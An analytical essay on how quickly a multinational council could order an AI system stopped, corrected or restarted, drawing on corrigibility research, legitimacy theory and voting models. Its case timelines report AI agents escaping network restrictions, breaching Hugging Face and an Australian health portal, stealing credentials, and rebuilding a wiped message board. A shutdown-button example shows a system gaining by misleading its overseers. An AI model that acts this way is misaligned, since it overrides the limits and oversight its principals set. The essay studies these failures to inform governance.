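# Speed and legitimacy in multinational authority over AI shutdown and correction

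## What a multinational authority over AI would decide

A multinational authority over artificial intelligence (AI) would be a body set up jointly by many states that could order an advanced AI system to stop, or order changes to it. In the stronger form, developers would build the system to accept the body's instructions as final, ahead of those of the company that made it. The main objection is that such a body would decide too slowly, because international bodies mostly work by discussion and vote. How serious this objection is depends on what the body has to decide and how soon each decision is needed.

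### Corrigible systems and their principals

The idea starts from corrigibility, a property that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues defined in *Corrigibility* (2015). An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such a system at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate the people who make those attempts, it repairs or reports broken safety measures, and it creates new systems only if they are corrigible too.

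Ordinary software gives no trouble here, because it has no way to plan around the person at the switch. A more capable system might. Almost any goal goes better if the system pursuing it keeps running, so the system has a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it anything like a wish to survive. Soares and colleagues worked this out for a toy case with a shutdown button. The system earns value from its job if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward *c* for shutting down if somebody does. It can also interfere, for example by misleading the people near the button. Interference costs it an amount *k* of the job's value and raises by *d* the chance that the button stays unpressed. Write *v* for the value of the job after interference, and *p* for the chance that nobody would have pressed the button anyway. Interference then pays whenever

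*d* × (*v* − *c*) > *p* × *k*

With made-up numbers (*v* = 100, *c* = 20, *d* = 0.3, *p* = 0.5, *k* = 10), the left side is 24 and the right side is 5, so the system does better by misleading people. A larger reward for shutting down removes that incentive, but if the reward is too large, the system gains by getting its button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. The same arithmetic applies if a council controls the button, so a system that is not corrigible gains by swaying or delaying the members.

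Soares and colleagues could balance the two payoffs in the simplest case, but they found no design that met all their conditions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims to offer such a design, with proofs that rest on stated assumptions. According to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), building agents that defer to legitimate authority and also hold to ethical limits against misuse is still an unsolved problem. A plan that relies on an AI system obeying a council therefore depends on engineering that researchers have not settled.

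The definition also does not specify whose corrections count. If a system let anybody alter it, a thief who gained access could take control of it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. The principal is the person or body whose instructions developers build the system to accept as final. Users can give the system work, but they cannot overrule the principal.

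Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose AI systems whose only goal is to keep their designated principals able to guide and correct them. In one of their examples, a principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and they count a refusal as a failure because the system is pursuing something other than the principal's control. This design leaves moral judgement to the humans in charge, so it matters a great deal who they are. Potham and Harms therefore call for certified principals, audits and legal liability, and for technical limits on some harmful actions whatever the principal commands, though such limits are in tension with unconditional deference. They leave systems with several principals to later research, so a council in that role is further from working practice than a single operator.

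### Why some would choose an international body

A company might train a system to schedule ships, cranes and crews, and ports in thirty countries might come to depend on it. Today the company would be the principal. The host state, meaning the state with legal power over the developer or the data centre, could also intervene. The other twenty-nine countries would have no say in when the system stops, even though their ports run on it.

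If a council of all thirty takes the principal's place, dispatchers still give the system its daily work and the company still maintains it, but a council order to stop overrides both. Suppose a port operator discovers one night that the system has been opening accounts on other firms' computers. The operator raises the alarm, and the council votes to stop the system. It halts in every port, leaves no copy running elsewhere and hands its records to the engineers.

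One argument for such a council is that its authority could extend across companies and countries. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that each AI company or country can slow its own pace but not that of the others. They also point out that Anthropic's published rules and a draft code from Microsoft AI already require that models never resist shutdown. Those rules leave open who controls the shutdown. Another argument is that a corrigible system puts its abilities at the disposal of whoever it answers to, so everyone else has a reason to worry if that is a single company or government.

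Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list international legitimacy among the advantages of their preferred plan. They want states to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand. This authority would apply to developers and their computers, and would not require any AI system to recognise a council as its principal. The two arrangements could coexist, and the question of speed arises for both. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars have looked for models of an international AI institution in bodies as different as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the physics laboratory CERN, and in arms control treaties, though many of them think it a mistake to copy any one directly.

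No international body has general power to stop AI systems worldwide. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments can regulate only within their own borders. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes many international forums on AI, but only a few states that are continuously active in the most significant work.

### Four decisions inside "control"

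A council in charge of the port system would have to make four separate decisions, which differ in how long they can wait and in what it takes to reverse them.

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Developers can save copies as they go, so a stopped run can usually resume later from the last copy, with some loss of time and money. When a model under training can act on a network, stopping the run may be as urgent as stopping a product, even though the model is not yet in use. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

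Stopping a deployed system is the decision most likely to be needed within hours or less, because the system is already acting and its mistakes accumulate. The council can lift a stop order at any time, but some of its effects can't be undone, such as food spoiling in port or medicine arriving late. A wrong stop therefore does harm, though usually less than a disaster that a stop would have prevented.

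Correction means changing what a system is or aims at, for instance by retraining it. Once a stop holds, there is seldom much hurry, so the council has time to hear engineers who disagree about the cause. It needs that time because a correction raises questions that a stop does not. Thirty governments could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether the retrained port system should favour perishable food over fuel when a harbour is full. Corrections are also harder to undo than stops. Engineers may keep the old version, but by the time anyone wants it back, ports will have reorganised around the new one. The extreme case is a correction that changes whom the system accepts as its principal, since the old principal could then lose the means of reversing it.

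After a shutdown, somebody has to decide whether the system may run again. Pressure for a quick answer will come mostly from the people losing money, but restarting too early can bring back the danger that prompted the shutdown. At OpenAI, staff rebuilt the service the agents had been misusing and wiped the message board the agents used to communicate. The agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. For frontier AI as a whole, Barnett and Scher would keep a halt in place until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, and they think this could take decades of research.

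While a council cannot agree on whether to stop an AI system, the system keeps running, so delay is dangerous. Delay over a restart is fairly safe, though expensive, because the system stays off. There is no obvious reason why the same body, voting by the same rule, should make both decisions.

### Two senses of legitimacy

Speed would matter much less if people obeyed whoever gave the order first. Whether they should and whether they will are both questions about legitimacy, but in different senses. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes the two. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. A host state could therefore ignore a council that has the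 right to halt the port system, and people could trust a council that doesn't deserve it.

The most useful part of their account for emergencies is their concept of content-independent reasons. People subject to a legitimate institution have a reason to comply with its rules, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they think a particular rule is good. A host state that receives a stop order at night may have to shut down a profitable system before its own experts have seen the evidence. If it complies only after deciding for itself that the order is correct, it is treating the council as an adviser.

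Buchanan and Keohane reject the traditional view that such a right comes from the consent of states. Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's consent would let tyrannies veto the legitimacy of any institution. They treat the continuing consent of democratic states as presumptively necessary but not sufficient, because weak states often have little choice but to join, which makes their consent hardly voluntary, and because officials exercise discretion far from any voter. The political conditions for worldwide democracy, the obvious remedy, do not exist. Under their own standard, an institution must not persist in serious injustice, must bring some benefit over the alternatives, and must have integrity. Outsiders must also be able to question and revise its goals. They developed this standard with bodies such as the World Trade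 Organization in mind, and it does not settle how much consent is needed for an order that must be issued the same day.

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, makes a different distinction, between legitimacy based on participation (input) and legitimacy based on results (output). Input legitimacy comes from decisions that express what the governed actually prefer. Output legitimacy comes from decisions that serve their common interest and solve problems they could not solve alone. Consensus does very well by the input test because everyone has agreed to the decision, but where preferences conflict, the search for it can prevent any effective solution. Scharpf adds that moving power to a higher level makes sense in terms of results only if member governments cannot block its decisions. But majority rule over dissenting members requires a shared identity strong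 enough that the losers trust the winners to consider their welfare. Scharpf was discussing democracies and the European Union. If such trust is hard to establish there, it will be harder to establish in a council that includes rival powers.

### The objection and the opposite fear

All of this makes a strong case against a multinational authority. Thirty governments have to agree that something is wrong with the port system. They will have seen different evidence, and the host state's company loses money for every hour the system is offline. If each member holds a veto, a single government can block a shutdown that all the others support, and it can do so by doing nothing. A council of three could decide over the telephone, but then twenty-seven countries would take orders from three, which is close to the arrangement the council was supposed to replace. The system keeps running while the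 members deliberate, and even a perfectly representative vote comes too late if the damage is already irreversible.

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who also wrote the corrigibility proposal with Potham, told 80,000 Hours that acting too late could matter more with AI than with other technologies. Engineers can redesign an aeroplane after it crashes, but if a superintelligent machine killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the point to institutions, arguing that when a decision cannot be reversed, control exists only if somebody can step in beforehand. A slow council might even do harm if companies and host states wait for its ruling when they would otherwise have acted on their own.

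Some people who are not hostile to international institutions share this worry. After the United Nations Security Council debated AI in September 2025, the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, observed that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams. Drafters of AI treaties have also felt torn between speed and legitimacy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) pairs a technical body meant to make rapid decisions with a council where any member can veto them.

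Acting late damages a council's legitimacy as well as safety. A council that always acts after the harm is done brings little benefit over the alternatives, so it does badly by Buchanan and Keohane's standard, and it fails Scharpf's test of results however fairly its members voted. But this objection applies mainly to decisions to stop an AI system, because corrections and restarts leave time for a broad council to deliberate. Even for stops, not every member has to vote each time, since states could agree beforehand that a few officials may act first.

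That remedy raises the opposite fear, because corrigibility removes a check that human institutions usually have, the subordinate who refuses an order. If the port system accepts its principal's order to stop as final, it will halt for a mistaken or bribed official just as it would for a wise one. A state with influence over those officials could have its rivals' systems halted and leave its own running. Misusing the power to correct would be worse, since whoever holds it can change what the systems are for. Scharpf's idea of legitimacy from results includes protection against this kind of abuse, so speed alone would not make an authority legitimate by that standard. Even Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt, rate the risk of locking in a bad political order as medium under their plan, though they rate it as high under a United States project to take unilateral control of AI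 development.

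## How long an AI emergency leaves for a decision

A vote is only one of the steps between the first sign of trouble and a stopped system. Someone has to notice that something is wrong (detection), and someone has to work out which system is causing it and who runs that system (attribution). A person or a council then weighs the evidence and decides whether to order a stop (decision). It also takes time for the warning to reach whoever decides and for the order to reach the people at the controls (transmission). Those people then have to carry out the order (execution).

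The time budget is the time between the first sign of trouble and the point where the harm cannot be undone. "First sign" means the first trace that existed, such as a line in a log, whether or not anybody read it. A response comes in time if

detection + attribution + decision + transmission + execution < time budget

Suppose that after 48 hours the port system described earlier has so many accounts on other firms' computers that nobody can find and close them all. An operator notices after 10 hours, engineers need 6 more to trace the accounts to the system, sending messages takes 1, and halting the system takes 3. These steps total 20 hours, which leaves the council 28 for its vote. A council that needs 40 hours would be too late, but it could act in time if it shortened its procedure to 20. If the operator notices only after 45 hours, the other steps bring the total to 55, and the council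 is too late even if it decides instantly.

A faster vote can make a late response timely only if the other four steps together fit within the time available, and it can never save more time than the vote used to take. A small saving might be enough in a close case, but voting faster usually helps only when the decision is the longest step. If detection takes two months, cutting a vote from three days to one makes little difference.

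The sum slightly oversimplifies, because steps can overlap and the victim of an attack can shut the attacker out without knowing who it is. Nobody knows the exact time budget during an emergency, but three cases from the summer of 2026 are dated well enough to show where the time went.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the July attack lists the main events to the minute. OpenAI's agents had been misusing an internal store of software packages. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, soon after staff rebuilt the store, the agents found a new way through it to the internet. At 04:38 on 11 July, a Hugging Face server opened a data file that an agent had rigged, which exposed the server's internal settings. Live credentials for Hugging Face's systems were on the agents' shared message board 26 minutes later. By 00:50 on 13 July, about 44 hours after the settings were exposed, the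 agents had downloaded private source code.

Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company published a notice on 16 July, still without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were the likely source until 20 July, and it announced this on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

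Detection took longest. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came at 12:03 on 19 July, eleven days after they had returned to the internet. It came from a different intrusion, into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. Attribution then took OpenAI about a day; Hugging Face had needed a week, counting from the day it cut off access.

A council vote could not have helped during the attack, because on 11 July nobody could have told the council which company to send an order to. Hugging Face needed no permission to protect its own servers, but that did not stop OpenAI's agents, which kept running for another six days. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the test runs five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had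 read 956 stored secrets, including passwords and keys, and taken over one of the machines their test environment ran on. A council would have had to act in less than five and a half hours to improve on OpenAI's response, which was already too slow to protect the secrets.

There had been plenty of time three weeks earlier, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was probing its research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using the software store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems two weeks later, so a council that took a week to vote would still have been in time. But somebody would have had to tell the council about the alert, and its members would have had to overrule engineers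 who had looked at the evidence and seen nothing urgent. The 27 June decision was quick but wrong, and OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Much of this chronology relies on OpenAI's own account. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also examined the incident, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June alert and the response on 19 and 20 July, the parts where OpenAI has the most reason to want to look prompt.

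### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026, the United States government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that the company had released on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June with a report on how its researchers had got around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's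 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), nearly three hours after the reported deadline. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

Stopping the models took roughly a day from Amazon's call, and most of that time was spent on the decision. Anthropic switched both models off less than five hours after receiving the order. The order covered only foreign nationals, but the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

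Here a council vote could have changed the outcome. The developer was known, somebody had written up the evidence, and the company obeyed within hours. A council that needed three days would have left Fable 5 online over the weekend. Whether that would have done any harm is disputed. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the matter seriously. Anthropic answered that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the technique had turned up only minor, already known vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it added that all the models it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and also thought the response was out of proportion.

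If she is right, the stop was a false alarm, and a slower body that insisted on seeing the evidence first would have done better. Such a body might also have included some of the countries whose citizens the order cut off. If the officials are right, waiting for the evidence would have left a dangerous tool available to the public for two more days.

The restart took much longer than the stop. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. During that time, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards. An international council could have met several times in those 19 days.

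### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, while researching medical spending for an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The agent got in at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC). OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September.

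The email went to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff then had to check that the weakness was real. They confirmed it on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. the same day. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

Detection again took longest, at about 55 days. Australian government systems had also missed the break-in, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look at why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Passing on the warning took another 29 days. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* points to OpenAI's rules for publishing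 such incidents, which put cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track". Those rules might explain a late public announcement, but they are a weaker excuse for taking so long to email the agency privately.

No vote could have prevented this break-in, because the agent had accessed the files and left long before any human knew. If Services Australia had shut the portal down as soon as it opened the email, the portal would have gone offline 84 days after the break-in instead of 88. Requiring developers to report incidents within a few days of finding them would have saved several weeks, and it would not require an emergency vote.

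The damage seems to have been slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the agency rated the impact as low. But the length of the delay did not depend on the damage, and an agent doing something much worse in that portal could have had the same 84 days.

The times for each step in the three cases are roughly these:

| Step | Hugging Face | Fable 5 | Medicare portal |
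|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 11 days, from internet access to the alert | at most about 2 days after release | 55 days |
| Attribution | 1 day for OpenAI, 7 for Hugging Face | not needed | not needed, since OpenAI was reviewing its own runs |
| Decision | under 6 hours | under 1 day | 4 days, mostly spent checking the report |
| Transmission | within one company | a phone call and a letter | about 30 days |
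| Execution | 1 day to block the test, 10 to shut down the last copy in the model family | under 5 hours | the same day |

### Hours, days and weeks

These cases suggest sorting emergencies by how much time they leave, since a procedure that works for one kind will fail for another.

An active intrusion leaves minutes to hours for a decision. The attack is automated, so it can continue around the clock, and each password it finds gives it access to more systems. Stolen secrets can't be taken back. At Hugging Face, 26 minutes passed between the first leak and the credentials appearing on the message board, which is a fair measure of the pace. A council would struggle to reach its members by phone in that time, so either whoever is operating the system has to stop it, or an official who already has permission has to order the stop.

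A faulty model that is already in use will more often leave days. The fault does harm only as people discover it and learn to exploit it, and in the meantime the developer may be able to block the particular misuse without switching off the whole model. The speed at which this happens varies greatly. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic and several other companies began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Two of its four criteria, the effort needed to turn the technique into an attack and how easily people can get hold of it, are in effect estimates of the time available for a decision. A technique that only a few friendly researchers know leaves time for a hearing. The worst cases, such as a jailbreak that is already helping somebody to cripple power grids or banks, are as urgent as intrusions, even though they arise from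 a product on sale. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures in these cases as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

A worrying training run can leave weeks or more for a decision if the model cannot reach anything outside, because it does not harm the public while it only computes. OpenAI's history before the July attack indicates the scale. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to break through the software store to get files it could not reach. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet that way, and around then an internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. Another 46 days passed before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI stopped all training of the model mainly responsible on 25 July, two months after its team first noticed something.

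Even a council that met once a month could have discussed the matter before July. But nobody could have known on 26 May that the trouble would take 46 days to spread to another company, and a council that thinks it has until next month may be mistaken. The agents were also already reaching outside during training, so part of this seemingly slow case could have become a fast one on any day.

### Whether states are always too slow

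Some AI emergencies leave states enough time to act. In the Fable 5 case, the United States went from a telephone call to a withdrawn model in about a day. Services Australia took its portal offline on the day it confirmed the problem. But in both cases a single government was acting within its own jurisdiction. The United States was the host state, the company was willing to obey, and there were no twenty-nine partners to win over. The Fable 5 case therefore doesn't settle whether a council of states could act in time. How much time a council would add depends on its voting rule and on how much it delegates.

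Once an intrusion is under way, a council that first has to assemble and vote will almost certainly be too late. In July 2026, even the company running the agents was too late.

People often argue that many AI emergencies develop slowly, and there were several slow cases in 2026. Fortune (2026) described one on a German wiki, where AI agents kept posting after moderators began deleting their pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visits that researchers linked to OpenAI, and the public learned of it in September. Perez mentions that OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that summer at the US government's request. That decision could be made before the public had access to the model.

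But the reply conflates slow responses with slow-moving harm. In the Medicare case the response was slow, but the harm was over within hours at most. A long gap between a break-in and its discovery gives a council no more time to prevent the harm. The warnings at OpenAI in May and June are better evidence, because somebody had noticed the trouble while the worst of it was still avoidable. The German wiki case seems to fall in between, since moderators knew something was wrong while the agents were still active, but apparently didn't know whose agents they were.

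Nobody has counted how many AI emergencies leave days or weeks for a decision. The closest evidence is Perez's study of 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models classified under rules he had fixed beforehand. It found no stop of any kind in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, either the legal authority or the technical means was usually missing, and for AI agents it was mostly the technical means. The study doesn't measure time, and language models can misclassify incident reports. Still, as in the three timelines, a slow vote was rarely the obstacle.

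Assuming the same will hold for a far more capable system would be risky. If such a system knew it was being watched, it could hide the early signs. Detection would then take longer and use up most of the time budget. Even though the agents of 2026 left their notes where anyone looking through the software store could see them, OpenAI's incident response leaders did not understand what the notes meant until after the attack.

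## How voting rules affect delay and error

How much time a council adds to an emergency response depends on how many of its members have to agree before a stop order goes out. A small model gives a sense of the sizes involved. Take a council of *n* members that orders a stop as soon as *k* of them have agreed. Each member takes *m* hours on average to agree, independently of the others. Assume also that a member who has not yet agreed is as likely to do so in the next hour as in any other, which statisticians call an exponential waiting time. The average wait for the order is then

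*m* × (1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1))

The average wait is a sum with one term for each agreement needed. If five members each take 24 hours on average, the first agreement comes after 24/5 = 4.8 hours, because any of the five can supply it. Four members remain, so the second takes another 24/4 = 6 hours, the third 8, the fourth 12 and the fifth 24. The average wait for a stop is therefore 4.8 hours if any one member can order it, 18.8 hours if a majority of three must agree, and 54.8 hours if all five must agree. More than two-fifths of the wait for unanimity is for the last member.

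A larger council is slower under unanimity, but not necessarily under majority rule. With thirty members, a majority of sixteen would take about 18 hours, much like three out of five, but unanimity would take 96. Delay also depends on whether members decide at the same time or in turn. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) compare committees, whose members all judge a proposal at once, with hierarchies, in which each level sees only what the level below has approved. They expect hierarchies to lose the most time. If the five members had to approve one after another, unanimity would take 120 hours instead of 54.8.

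A voting rule can miss a deadline even when its average delay is shorter than the time allowed. In the earlier port example, the council had 28 hours to vote. A majority would take 18.8 hours on average but miss the deadline 18% of the time, and unanimity would miss it 85% of the time. The model also favors the fastest rule, because it lets some governments answer almost at once. If every member needed at least six hours for translation and briefing, and the average response still took 24 hours, the first agreement would take 9.6 hours on average, twice as long as before, while the third would take 20.1.

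### Missed emergencies and false alarms

The number of votes also affects how often the council gets the answer wrong. Sah and Stiglitz wrote about firms choosing projects, where the two possible errors are turning down a good project and accepting a bad one. For a council these become a missed emergency and a false alarm. If each member votes for a stop with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least *k* votes is the sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of

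C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*. Suppose each member recognises a real emergency with probability 0.9 and mistakes a harmless event for one with probability 0.05. These numbers are made up, but they describe fairly competent governments. The 28-hour column counts a member's vote only if the member both recognises the emergency and agrees in time.

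| Votes needed, out of five | Average wait if everyone agrees eventually | Real emergencies stopped, no deadline | Real emergencies stopped within 28 hours | False alarms that lead to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 hours | over 99.9% | 99% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 10.8 hours | over 99.9% | 93% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 18.8 hours | 99.1% | 72% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 30.8 hours | 91.9% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 54.8 hours | 59.0% | 9% | almost none |

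If a stop requires unanimity, five members who each recognize a real emergency nine times out of ten will together miss about four emergencies in ten, even with unlimited time. Both unanimity and the opposite rule, which lets any one member order a stop, get worse as the council grows. With thirty members, unanimity would catch only 4% of real emergencies, and the one-member rule would turn 79% of false alarms into stops.

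With thresholds in between, larger committees make fewer mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a very large committee makes practically none if the required share of votes lies between the two individual probabilities, here 5% and 90%. This is one of a family of results called jury theorems. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes their message as the optimistic one that crowds are wise in suitable circumstances. A council of rival governments might not provide those circumstances.

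### A member who always refuses

The results so far assume that every member tries to get the answer right. Now suppose that one of the five always refuses, perhaps because its own company runs the system. A unanimity rule then catches no emergencies. A majority rule needs three of the other four members to agree, so it still catches 94.8% of emergencies, but the average wait rises from 18.8 to 26 hours.

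One member's power to block a unanimous decision matters more than the average wait, because better procedures can shorten a wait. With secure telephones and delegates on duty at night, each member's average response time might fall from 24 hours to one. Willing members would then reach unanimity in 2.3 hours, faster than under any rule in the table. But if one member refused, the council still could not reach a unanimous decision. Refusal is most likely when the host state has a lot to lose and will not act on its own, which is also when a council is most useful.

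A government can also refuse by asking for more and more evidence, and for the first day or two nobody can tell whether it is being careful or stalling. Some apparent slowness in international bodies may therefore be refusal.

Political scientist George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is required to change the status quo. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council is a veto player for most important decisions. Adding veto players, or moving them further apart in what they want, can make change harder but never easier. Under a three-of-five rule, no single member is a veto player, since the other four can supply the three votes needed.

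Tsebelis's European example shows what a change of voting rule might do. Until 1987, the governments of the European Community in practice decided by unanimity in the Council of Ministers. The Single European Act then introduced qualified majority voting, which requires a large majority but not everyone. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and Tsebelis says the single market was complete within five years. This is only an illustration, because those governments had also just agreed that they wanted a single market and had years to build it.

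An extra veto does not always make agreement harder. Tsebelis shows that a veto player whose wishes lie between those of the others is "absorbed", meaning that it will accept anything the others all accept. In a council of thirty, the host state and the state most afraid of the system might be the only two whose vetoes matter. But absorption does not account for how quickly members answer. The other twenty-eight governments still have to read the file and reply, so they add to the wait even if they would accept any deal between those two.

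### Members who rely on the same report

The low error rates for a majority come from members checking one another's mistakes, which works only if they make different mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, argue that what it means for opinions to be independent depends on circumstances such as the evidence everybody sees. Members who never speak to each other can still all be wrong if they have read the same misleading report.

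In the extreme case, all five members vote exactly as one shared intelligence report suggests. The council is then in effect a single voter, so every threshold catches 90% of real emergencies and turns 5% of false alarms into stops. Suppose instead that members follow the shared report in half of all alarms and judge independently in the rest. A majority of three would catch 94.6% of emergencies, compared with 99.1% if members always judged independently, and its rate of needless stops would rise about twentyfold, from 0.12% to 2.6%. Unanimity would catch more emergencies, 74.5% instead of 59%, because a single holdout is less likely when members vote alike.

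Members of a council on AI would be prone to shared errors, because much of the evidence about a system is in its developer's logs. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at their agents' strange behaviour and saw no need to stop the test. If a council had relied on their account, five or even thirty members would probably have made the same mistake as one. A second team with its own access to the logs could improve accuracy more than adding twenty-five governments, though its inspection would also take time.

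Delays can be shared too. If every voter waits twelve hours for the same technical briefing, that adds twelve hours to every average wait in the table, and a lower voting threshold does not reduce the added time.

The size of a council may also change how its members vote. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* argues that each member of a larger group has less influence on the result, which can magnify individual biases when members have a personal stake in how they vote. A delegate who expects blame for backing a needless stop has more reason to abstain when their vote is unlikely to be decisive. Sah and Stiglitz's analysis and the table both hold individual error rates constant as a committee grows, so both may make large councils look better than they are.

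### What a higher threshold costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a person would choose without knowing which decisions will come up later. (This is not the Buchanan who wrote with Keohane on legitimacy.) Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* weighs two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses that other people's decisions may impose on you. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because you can refuse anything that would harm you. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the threshold, steeply near unanimity, because each person's consent becomes indispensable and people can gain by holding out for a better bargain. The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost. The argument doesn't favour 51% in particular, and different kinds of decision may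 call for different rules.

For a port country, the external cost of council decisions is the risk that other members shut down a system it depends on. Unanimity protects it from that risk, but not from a dangerous system that keeps running because the council cannot agree. In a companion chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock treat a failure to take worthwhile joint action as a failure to remove an external cost. In an emergency, then, the cost of a slow decision includes the damage the system does while the members talk, which can be far larger than the cost of the meeting. Countries outside the council bear the costs of both shutdowns and delay, and have no vote to protect them.

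*The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter in the same series, acknowledges that a single decision-maker would be best if only decision costs mattered. It adds that the risk of external costs has to temper this conclusion, just as decision costs temper the case for unanimity.

### Few to stop, many to restart

Sah and Stiglitz offer a way to turn these considerations into a number of votes. Their summary measure, which they write as β, becomes the following for a stop:

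β = (share of alarms that are false × cost of a needless stop) / (share of alarms that are real × harm that a stop prevents)

The best voting threshold rises with β. With the five members in the table and no deadline, it is one vote if β is below about 0.002, two votes up to 0.38, three up to 65 and four up to about 11,000.

If one alarm in ten is real and a missed emergency does 100 times as much harm as a needless stop, then β is (0.9 × 1)/(0.1 × 100) = 0.09. Requiring two votes out of five then gives the lowest expected loss. Measured in needless stops, the expected loss per alarm is 0.20 with one vote, 0.02 with two, 0.09 with three and 4.1 under unanimity. If the stop must also come within 28 hours, requiring one vote is better than requiring two (0.28 against 0.75), because the second vote too often comes too late.

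The same formula applies to a restart, but a yes vote now lets the system run, so the dangerous error is approving an unsafe restart. Suppose that half of all proposals to restart are safe, that members recognise a safe one with probability 0.9 and wrongly approve an unsafe one with probability 0.05, and that restarting an unsafe system does 100 times as much harm as keeping a safe one off. Then β is (0.5 × 100)/(0.5 × 1) = 100, and the best threshold is four votes out of five. Members are as accurate as before, and a disaster is still as harmful relative to a needless interruption, so requiring two votes to stop and four to restart reflects the same preference for avoiding the worse error.

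Tsebelis declines to call stability good or bad in itself, because that depends on whether you like the status quo. A stop changes the status quo from a running system to a halted one. If a council requires the same high threshold to stop a system and to restart it, the rule is cautious about restarts but reckless about letting a system keep running.

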